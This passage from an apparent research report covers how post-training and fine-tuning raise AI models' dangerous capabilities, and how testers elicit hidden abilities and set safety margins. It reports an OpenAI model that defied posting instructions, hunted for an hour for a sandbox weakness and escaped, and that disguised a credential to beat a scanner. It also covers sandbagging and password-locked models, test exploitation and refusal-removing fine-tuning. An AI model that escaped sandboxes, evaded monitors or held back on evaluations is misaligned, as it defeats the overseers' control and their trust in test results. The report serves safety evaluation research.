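| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

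Higher scores are better on all three tests. For the last two, Astra's figure is the higher of two versions' scores, and OpenAI had trained one of those versions not to refuse. These results show that general improvement doesn't carry over equally to every dangerous field. Programming and hacking share many skills, and programs can check the results in both, but predicting the outcome of an unpublished biology experiment may depend on knowledge that a model doesn't gain by getting better at programming.

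### A later version that changed category

GPT-6.2 Astra is a closer example of an update that crosses a threshold. In the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to advance AI research. It is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. This new version in the Astra line therefore moved into a higher category in one field and stayed in the same category in the others.

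OpenAI's tests for self-improvement include finding out why research experiments failed, writing faster programs for its chips, training a small language model more quickly, and improving an already-trained language model through further training. Mowshowitz calls the gain on the small-model test a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful.

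Measured progress in other areas depended on who did the testing. The security firm Irregular found no gain in cybersecurity over GPT-6 Astra, while Mowshowitz judges from the results as a whole that there was a moderate improvement. In biology, OpenAI's own results changed little, but Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

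The version number doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has the same pre-trained base as GPT-6 Astra, so the new rating can't be attributed to post-training. It is also unclear whether the gain was unforeseen. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first *released* model at High, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview, did not bring a comparable change. It scored only modestly higher on cyber tests, and Anthropic found that its ability to automate AI research was on the expected trend. In biology, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The company thinks that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

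An unexpectedly high score at one checkpoint can also come from a flaw in the test. OpenAI used a test that gives the model five candidate proteins and asks it to find the ones that bind to a target. Only one ever binds, but the test is meant to hide this from the model. Some intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's models inferred it from a setting in the test's software whose name included "single_true". The finished Astra scored 0% on the test, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tester who had seen an unusually high score from one of those checkpoints could easily have mistaken it for progress in biology. OpenAI has since retired the test.

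### The long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its tests before internal use had missed behaviour in another unreleased model, which it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an exercise in which a model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. The model found a good method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the exercise's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model chose GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work.

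In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It openly stated that it did this to get past the scanner.

Finding a hole in a sandbox takes ability as well as a willingness to ignore restrictions. OpenAI reports that earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up. But because those models stopped sooner, their failure doesn't show that they lacked the ability. A fair test would have instructed them to look for a weakness for an hour, and OpenAI describes no such test.

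Persistence also blurs the distinction, because it gives a model more attempts. Suppose each attempt to find a weakness has a 2% chance of success. A model that makes 50 independent attempts escapes in 64% of runs, compared with 2% for a model that gives up after one, even though it is no more skilled. For anyone relying on the sandbox, the risk rises as much as if the model had become a better hacker. Tests with short time limits would not detect the change, and OpenAI acknowledges that tests built for models that work for shorter periods can miss such behaviour.

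OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training this model to remember them better made it more likely to stay within its limits, so some of the misconduct seems to have come from forgetting instructions. The company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

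The tests were supposed to show whether the model was safe to use inside the company, and OpenAI does not report that the model crossed a capability threshold. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI publicly disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Was the gain unforeseen? | Did the model cross a danger threshold? | Is a post-training change the known cause? |
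|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, on one exploit | Unclear | None reported | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably, at least in its speed | No formal one reported, but Anthropic restricted access | No, and model size may explain part of it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, at least in its timing | Yes, Critical for cybersecurity | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Yes, High for AI self-improvement | No |
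| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Yes for its conduct, unclear for its ability | None reported | Partly, since OpenAI trained it for long tasks |

No case in the table clearly meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest example of a threshold crossed with little warning, but it was a new model. The long-horizon model has the best-documented link to a training goal, but much of what the tests missed was the model's inclinations rather than its capabilities. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of the relevant training came after pre-training.

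This is weak evidence that unforeseen crossings caused by post-training are rare, because developers seldom publish what they changed between versions. Where the cause is known, as with DeepSeek's R1-0528 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, the published evidence is benchmark scores, not a rating against a danger threshold. A developer could link post-training to a threshold result by comparing threshold test scores from checkpoints before and after a round of it. Anthropic and OpenAI already test intermediate checkpoints, so they may have some of these scores.

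## Can testers find out in advance what later fine-tuning would bring out?

Testers can fine-tune a copy of the model themselves, whereas comparing checkpoints shows the effect of post-training only after the developer has carried it out. They train the copy on tasks close to the dangerous one, test it, and treat its score as an estimate of what other people could reach. In experiments, this usually recovers abilities that a model already has but doesn't show. It is much less clear how well this method predicts abilities that someone could add with better data or a larger budget.

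### What the testers have to choose

Suppose testers want to know whether later training could make a model good at breaking into computer networks. They could proceed as follows:

1. Collect practice tasks that need similar skills, such as hacking exercises with known solutions.
2. Set some of them aside for the final test, preferably the hardest.
3. Train a copy of the model on the rest, using a separate set of tasks to decide when to stop.
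4. Give the original and the trained copy the same final test, with the same tools and time limits, and compare both scores with the threshold.

METR advises testers to fine-tune a raw model into a basic agent before testing it, so that it is generally useful. With this method, testers go further and train the model for the dangerous skill itself.

What a tester's own fine-tuning brings out depends heavily on the training data. Practice tasks very different from the dangerous task may bring out little, while tasks too similar to the final test can raise the score without making the model more useful elsewhere. The amount of training also matters. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that as supervised fine-tuning continued, small models kept improving on data like their training data after their performance on less familiar biological data had peaked. A tester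 who trains until the benchmark score stops rising may therefore train past the point where the model was most capable on new problems.

Budget matters too, although even a very small one can have an effect. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports improving an agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, by more than 40% relative to its starting point, which would take an agent from 50% to above 70%. This took only eight hours of computation on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or the equivalent. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs $24, and an attacker with $1 million could buy about 40,000 times as much computation.

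Testers who stop fine-tuning too early can also overestimate a protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A team that tried only 100 steps might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

The testing team's skill affects its choice of tasks, training settings and tools around the model. The score it reaches is therefore a *lower bound* on what is attainable, and others may do better with better data, more computing power or a training method that doesn't exist yet. The bound applies only to the test score, not to success in a real attack.

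### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models. Before the release, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "malicious fine-tuning".

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, a strong reinforcement-learning system, data on the dangerous subject, and a computing budget of, for example, over $1 million, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they continued reinforcement learning on a near-final checkpoint, using the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold there and that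 a little more training would not change this.

For biology, the researchers made a version of the model that rarely refused, then trained it on public and in-house question sets to answer questions while using a web browser. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added synthetic tasks for that skill. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, including ones at high-school and college level, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

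They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields. In biology, they also compared them with those of three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
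| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Level, both at 0% | Not compared |

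The biology scores rose substantially during training, but much of the rise came from the model no longer refusing questions and from its use of a browser. On the long-answer test, for example, the released model scored 0% because it refused the questions, while the trained version scored above the experts' 20%, so the jump is little evidence of new knowledge. On finding errors in protocols, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. This is stronger evidence of a limit than a low score from a model without that training would be.

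The training barely helped in cybersecurity, raising the score on professional exercises by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions by a stronger model and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts or actions. None of these added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of the exercises at least once. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

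OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company considered these results in its release decision. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights of the ordinary models but not those of the versions given this training.

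### How much the gpt-oss result supports

The comparison with other open models was cautious, in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Nobody had given those models the same special training, so their worst-case scores were probably higher than the ones in the comparison.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret, because a score below o3's is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold. OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks earlier, so o3 may not have been far below it.

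The cybersecurity result also depends on a fairly small training effort. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and included no unknown real-world flaws, and that they gave the model only simple tools. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6 used about six times as many tasks and brought large gains, including in cybersecurity, for at most $2.6 million per model. The models and tests differ, so gpt-oss might not have improved as much, but the attacker OpenAI imagined could have paid for a run on that scale.

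Additional pre-training is another gap in the testing. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. It found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had not had those other datasets cut. This suggests that an attacker would not gain much quickly by adding ordinary biology data, but the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone put the hazardous material back, which the researchers list as a possible source of further gains.

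They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of models could then reach a dangerous level in small steps that each look acceptable. By August 2026, open models had become much more capable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. A new open model that adds little to GLM-5.2 could be much more dangerous than gpt-oss was.

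### Later tests of this kind

Other developers have also used this method. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: the company's own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This addresses the same question as OpenAI's second, so the warning about small steps applies here too. However, the company looked beyond scores and considered whether the models' ease of customisation could make a harmful ability easier to use.

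Scale AI extended fine-tuning tests to biological foundation models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences. Its framework, BioRiskEval, tests whether further training can restore dangerous abilities that a developer tried to keep out. It also includes probing, which searches a model's internal activity for knowledge that its answers don't reveal. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which describes the framework, reports that all the experiments ran on four H100 chips.

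Policy proposals increasingly treat such tests as a requirement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers need to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights. It also asks them to consider the whole range of versions other people could make, including merged or compressed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that risk assessments of open models have to cover malicious fine-tuning, but says nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

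### Experiments with a known answer

When a model still fails a test after fine-tuning, either it can't learn the skill or the testers trained it badly. To tell these apart, researchers have hidden abilities in models and checked whether testers could get them back.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

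| What the testers had | How much of the hidden ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good example solutions to tasks with long answers | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Examples by a weaker model that were often wrong | Only part, however many examples they used |
| No good examples, but a way to grade answers, and a model that sometimes succeeded | Usually most of it |
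| The same, but a model that almost never succeeded | Little or nothing |

One long solution can be enough because the model doesn't need to learn the skill, and training only has to switch it from the weak behaviour to the strong one. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which carries much less information and is easier to memorise. In the last row, training has almost no successes to reinforce.

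The result with weak examples matters most for frontier models, since testers may have no stronger model to supply better examples. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test. In their experiments, a locked model trained on a weaker model's solutions outperformed that weaker model but often fell well short of its own hidden ability.

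In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with other methods on password-locked models and on a tougher "circuit-broken" kind, whose extra training changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs but not its weights, failed. In programming, the hardest case, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

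### When one example is enough, and when it isn't

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods in a larger experiment under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, including two designed to perform below their ability. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained.

Before they could train the models, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting was misleading because even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of honest models. The investigators then fine-tuned each model on one correct solution that a stronger Claude model had written for a test task. Whenever they tried this on a task where a model was holding back, the model fully recovered its hidden ability.

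The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. One of the deceptive models, Oak, held back only on the InterCode hacking exercises, and the investigators ran out of time before they could set up training for tasks that use tools. They tried training Oak on other tasks, but its hacking score didn't change. When the researchers later trained it on one hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 points.

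The other deceptive model, Cedar, held back on many tasks, and training on one of them usually improved its performance on the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that examples from one locked subject unlocked others, even ones with different passwords, but that examples from a subject where the model wasn't holding back did little. A tester who can't obtain examples of the dangerous task therefore can't assume that training on a harmless substitute will bring out the ability. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training a model not to refuse removed refusals but recovered no hidden ability, and most scores fell.

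Fine-tuning can also raise a score for trivial reasons. Honest models gained up to 10 points on some reasoning tests, and nearly all models reached close to 100% at noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one example. The investigators also picked the point in training where the test score was highest, which makes some random variation look like improvement. Using a separate set of tasks to choose when to stop, as OpenAI did for its hacking exercises, avoids that bias.

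### Cheaper methods and harder locks

Le and colleagues found a form of activation steering that does work on many locked models. It sets the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, whereas earlier attempts pushed that activity in a helpful direction. Across 11 password-locked models, the new method recovered roughly as much hidden performance as fine-tuning did, without changing any weights. On the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

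They also found why weaker pushes fail. In one model, they gradually moved the internal value from its locked position towards its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, then rose steeply. A tester who had gone only halfway would have seen almost no sign of the ability.

The method failed completely on the circuit-broken models. It also needs a few examples of the model's internal activity when it is being honest, and in these experiments the researchers often got them by supplying the password. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. The paper's alternative is to write the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability and gives an approximate picture of honest behaviour.

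Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a method's success on password-locked models may show only that the lock was weak. They have built test models that resist prompting and some kinds of further training much better than password-locked models do. Locks that form during a model's original training may also be harder to remove. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

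### Do these experiments say anything about new abilities?

The main objection to the known-answer experiments is that they start with an ability the model certainly has. Later post-training may teach the model something it couldn't do before, whatever one concludes about how often reinforcement learning creates abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this limit. They designed their models to show whether a method finds what a good prompt could bring out, and they say the results may not indicate what tools or further fine-tuning could add.

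This objection is largely right. Recovering a hidden skill from one example shows that the testers' training works, but it doesn't show how many examples a new skill would need. A new skill can also appear late in training, as it did in Sun and colleagues' robot-factory puzzles, so testers who run out of budget too early may report that training hardly helped.

The experiments are still useful as a check on a team's methods. If the team can't unlock an ability that a model is known to have, its failure to find that ability in an unknown model is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. Some results also went beyond recovering what the lock had hidden. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while a single example raised it by about 35. The example may have taught Oak a useful approach to the exercises, or brought out an ability that even the unlocked model didn't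 normally show. Either way, an evaluator would have learned something about the effect of later training that the password alone could not reveal.

A known-answer test for new abilities would need a different design. A developer could give a team an old model and a fixed budget, then compare the team's best result with the result of the company's later post-training on the same base. For example, a team that had only DeepSeek's R1 could try to match the scores of R1-0528. If the team consistently fell 15 points short, the developer would have some evidence of how far such tests underestimate later gains. The team could not use the later model's outputs, since training on them would give away part of the answer.

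### What it costs

Fine-tuning can take very little computation. The run behind s1, which nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition, took about seven chip-hours. But a test that imitates a well-funded attacker may cost over a million dollars, and the developer would have to pay again for each new model it wanted to test as thoroughly.

People's time is often the tighter limit. Wallace and colleagues needed biology data that a novice probably could not have assembled, and they had to block websites with solutions to the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had 80 person-hours for the phase that included training, but didn't get to the task that would have exposed Oak. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct example to train on. Reinforcement learning can replace examples only if someone can judge the results reliably, which is difficult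 when the task is to plan months of laboratory work.

A successful test also produces a more dangerous model than the one the developer started with. The trained copy needs at least as much protection as the original, and perhaps more, since a thief would not have to repeat the training.

### Models that outsiders can't train

Fine-tuning tests are clearly relevant for a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can fine-tune it too. If a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service, its users can't change the model, but the tests are still relevant because a thief could train stolen weights or the developer could post-train the model further.

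The developer can run such a test at any time, but outside evaluators usually can't. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that these evaluators mostly tested closed models through the same kind of access as customers, with the safeguards switched on. With that access, they can only use prompting, which performed poorly in the auditing game. The newer steering methods also require access to the model's internals. A company's fine-tuning service lets evaluators do more than prompt the model, but METR's experience with GPT-4 shows that it may not include the most effective kind of training.

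Some newer services allow much more. Tinker, run by Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers choose their own data and training procedure while the company keeps the weights. The company regards this as a stage between ordinary access and publishing the weights, because it can monitor use and withdraw access. In November 2026, it offered a new model through Tinker first. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the weights would follow about a week later, once outside safety testing was complete.

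An arrangement like this could let independent evaluators run their own fine-tuning tests on closed models. They would need an exemption from the service's usual rules, because its moderation is supposed to block the data needed for a realistic test of hacking or biology.

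## Can the size of later gains be forecast, and how large should a safety margin be?

A fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on what later training could achieve, so a developer also needs a safety margin for gains that its testers didn't reach. The size of the margin depends on the size of those gains, but a single forecast of them can vary tenfold depending on the value guessed for one input. AI agents have also begun to do post-training, which makes past rates of improvement a less reliable guide.

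### The margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic included a safety margin in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy because a model in training could pass a dangerous level between two tests. It designed the tests to trigger somewhat below that level. It planned to test each time *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods, quadrupled. It aimed for a margin of 6, meaning that a model that triggered a test would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

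Suppose a model in training falls just short of the trigger at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold and it is above the trigger, but its effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic intended this remaining margin to let training continue safely while the testers worked.

A finished model that just misses the trigger still has the full sixfold margin. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some post-training enhancements improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so the margin covers only the low end of that range. Anthropic also planned to check every three months whether better fine-tuning or scaffolding had changed the result. If a released model proved able to pass the tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in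 existing uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of a dangerous skill, its developer considers a score of 60% dangerous, and each doubling of effective compute adds 8 points. The number of doublings in a compute-equivalent gain is its base-2 logarithm, so the gain in points is 8 times that logarithm.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings | Points added | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
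| 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 19 | 59% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 27 | 67% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 35 | 75% |

The margin of 20 points equals 2.5 doublings, or a factor of about 5.7, which happens to be close to Anthropic's 6. It is barely enough to cover a fivefold gain. If each doubling added 9 points instead of 8, the same gain would exceed the margin and take the model to 61%.

The most doubtful assumption is that scores rise in a straight line, because test scores often follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. In the middle, the straight line works well enough. An S-curve with the same slope at 40% gives 59% and 74% for fivefold and 20-fold gains. Near the bottom, the line can badly underestimate later scores. Suppose each doubling triples the odds of success, and the latest doubling took a model from 0.7% to 2%. After a 20-fold gain, a straight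 line through those two scores predicts about 8%, while the S-curve predicts 70%.

The example also assumes that a gain on ordinary benchmarks carries over to the dangerous skill, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If better prompting alone would have raised the score from 40% to 50%, half the margin was gone before anyone trained the model further.

Scores from DeepSeek's update of R1 provide a rough test of a 20-point margin. The margin would have covered the change on seven of the eight benchmarks compared, but not on the HMMT mathematics competition, where the score rose by 37.7 points in about four months. Gains in hacking are probably closer to those in mathematics than to those in factual recall, since a program can check the result.

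### A forecast of the total gain

If new techniques keep arriving, a safety margin that is wide enough today will eventually be too narrow. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the nonprofit SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly this happens. They had in mind models whose weights are public or stolen, because people can keep adding techniques to such models for years.

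They proceeded in three steps:

1. They listed techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, many of them from the study by Davidson and colleagues. They estimated each one's gain on an "average task", usually by marking down the published figure.
2. They combined techniques of the same kind, with a discount for overlap. For example, they put the gain from showing a model a few solved examples at 26 and the gain from step-by-step reasoning at 3. They assumed that the second adds only the square root of 3 to the first, for a total of 45 instead of 78.
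3. They combined the five kinds (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice of solution and data) into one total.

The third step uses this formula, in which C₀ is the kind with the largest gain, C₁ the next largest, and so on:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The constant M measures how well different kinds of technique combine. If M is 1, their gains multiply in full, and if it is 0, only the largest gain counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, which they call arbitrary, and found that the total grew about tenfold a year. They also tried other values that seemed defensible. The last column below applies each growth rate to the worked example, assuming steady growth.

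| Value of M | Growth in total gain per year | How long the 20-point margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 15 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 11 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 6 months |

This is a very wide range for a developer deciding how long to trust a test result, and M is only one of many guesses. With M at 0.6, the formula combines the document's final estimates for the five kinds into a gain of about 45,000. A gain that large can't hold for every model and task. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming through such techniques. If they are right, GPT-2's gain on that task is capped below 10,000.

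Researchers tend to publish results on tasks where their technique does well, and part of the apparent progress comes from their having used more compute on these techniques over time. Both inflate the tenfold figure, while leaving out techniques whose gain nobody could quantify lowers it. Lifland and colleagues expected the added compute and the missing techniques to roughly cancel out, but they asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. They wanted experiments that add techniques to a fixed model one after another, because there was surprisingly little published research on how techniques combine.

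Their definition is also out of date, because it covers only enhancements with a one-time cost of at most 10% of the original training cost. Cursor has since used more compute to post-train a model than was used to pre-train it, so the forecast would exclude some of the largest recent efforts even if its rate were right.

Epoch AI's later central estimate of 10x for reasoning models is weak evidence for a tenfold yearly rate, even though the figures match. It measures one change in method instead of a year's accumulated techniques, and the individual values behind it vary so widely that any of the rates in the table would fit some of them.

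Lifland and colleagues came to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a measure, partly because it is inflated on tasks where extra pre-training barely helps. They tentatively recommend that forecasters track raw scores instead, preferably on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Extrapolating raw scores works if the scores are already rising, but not if every existing model scores at chance level, because then there is no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only for skills that the smaller models already showed.

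Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information in that situation. They measured how advanced a model is by its *pre-training loss*, which shows how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. They then described a model's performance on a task with a line that is flat up to a certain point and rises after it:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

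Here L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, A is how steeply performance then rises, and B is the chance-level score. Fine-tuning models on the task moved E towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. That regularity makes a forecast possible:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
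3. Fit a curve for how E depends on the number of examples D. The researchers used E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants estimated from the results.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve with checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual result, and the predictions succeeded on all four benchmarks. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked.

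| Benchmark | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A lead of 4 would give warning roughly one Anthropic testing interval in advance, and a lead of 2 roughly half an interval. The predictions were also less consistent than the table suggests. On GSM8K, one attempt narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

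The permitted error of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2 and APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would appear 0.15 nats further on, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats can separate a model from one more than four times its size, an error of 0.1 nats is substantial. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

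The method forecasts what a larger pre-trained model will do, but the question here is what more post-training will do to the same model. The more useful finding for that question is that a model that performs at chance level when prompted may do clearly better after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. In principle, testers could also use the fitted curve in reverse to estimate how many examples today's model would need, although Snell and colleagues did not try this. They warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether their predictions transfer to models trained in other ways, such as by distillation.

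In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational" scaling laws, which avoid training runs and instead use correlations across many model families to improve predictions. Snell and colleagues regard this approach as a complement to their own method. Such a law describes the models in its sample, so forecasters who use it must assume that future post-training will resemble the training those models received. A change like the arrival of reasoning training in 2024 could make that assumption false.

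None of these methods has faced a public test on a dangerous ability in the cases described earlier, including GPT-6 Astra's jump in cybersecurity.

### When AI agents do the post-training

All these forecasts rely on a record that human researchers produced, at a pace limited by how many experiments they had time to run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do the same work. An agent receives a small base model, one target benchmark, a single H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It must find or write its own code and training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and if an AI judge detects cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

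Pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks gives 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, software tool use, creative writing and health advice. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the companies' own post-training brought smaller gains.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Claude's first attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and trained once more with 30,000 examples. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 in chip time.

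Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark's first results. The later scores come from the paper *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), which introduces a new framework for such agents.

| Who did the post-training | Overall score | Share of the gap to the official versions closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
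| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | 100% |

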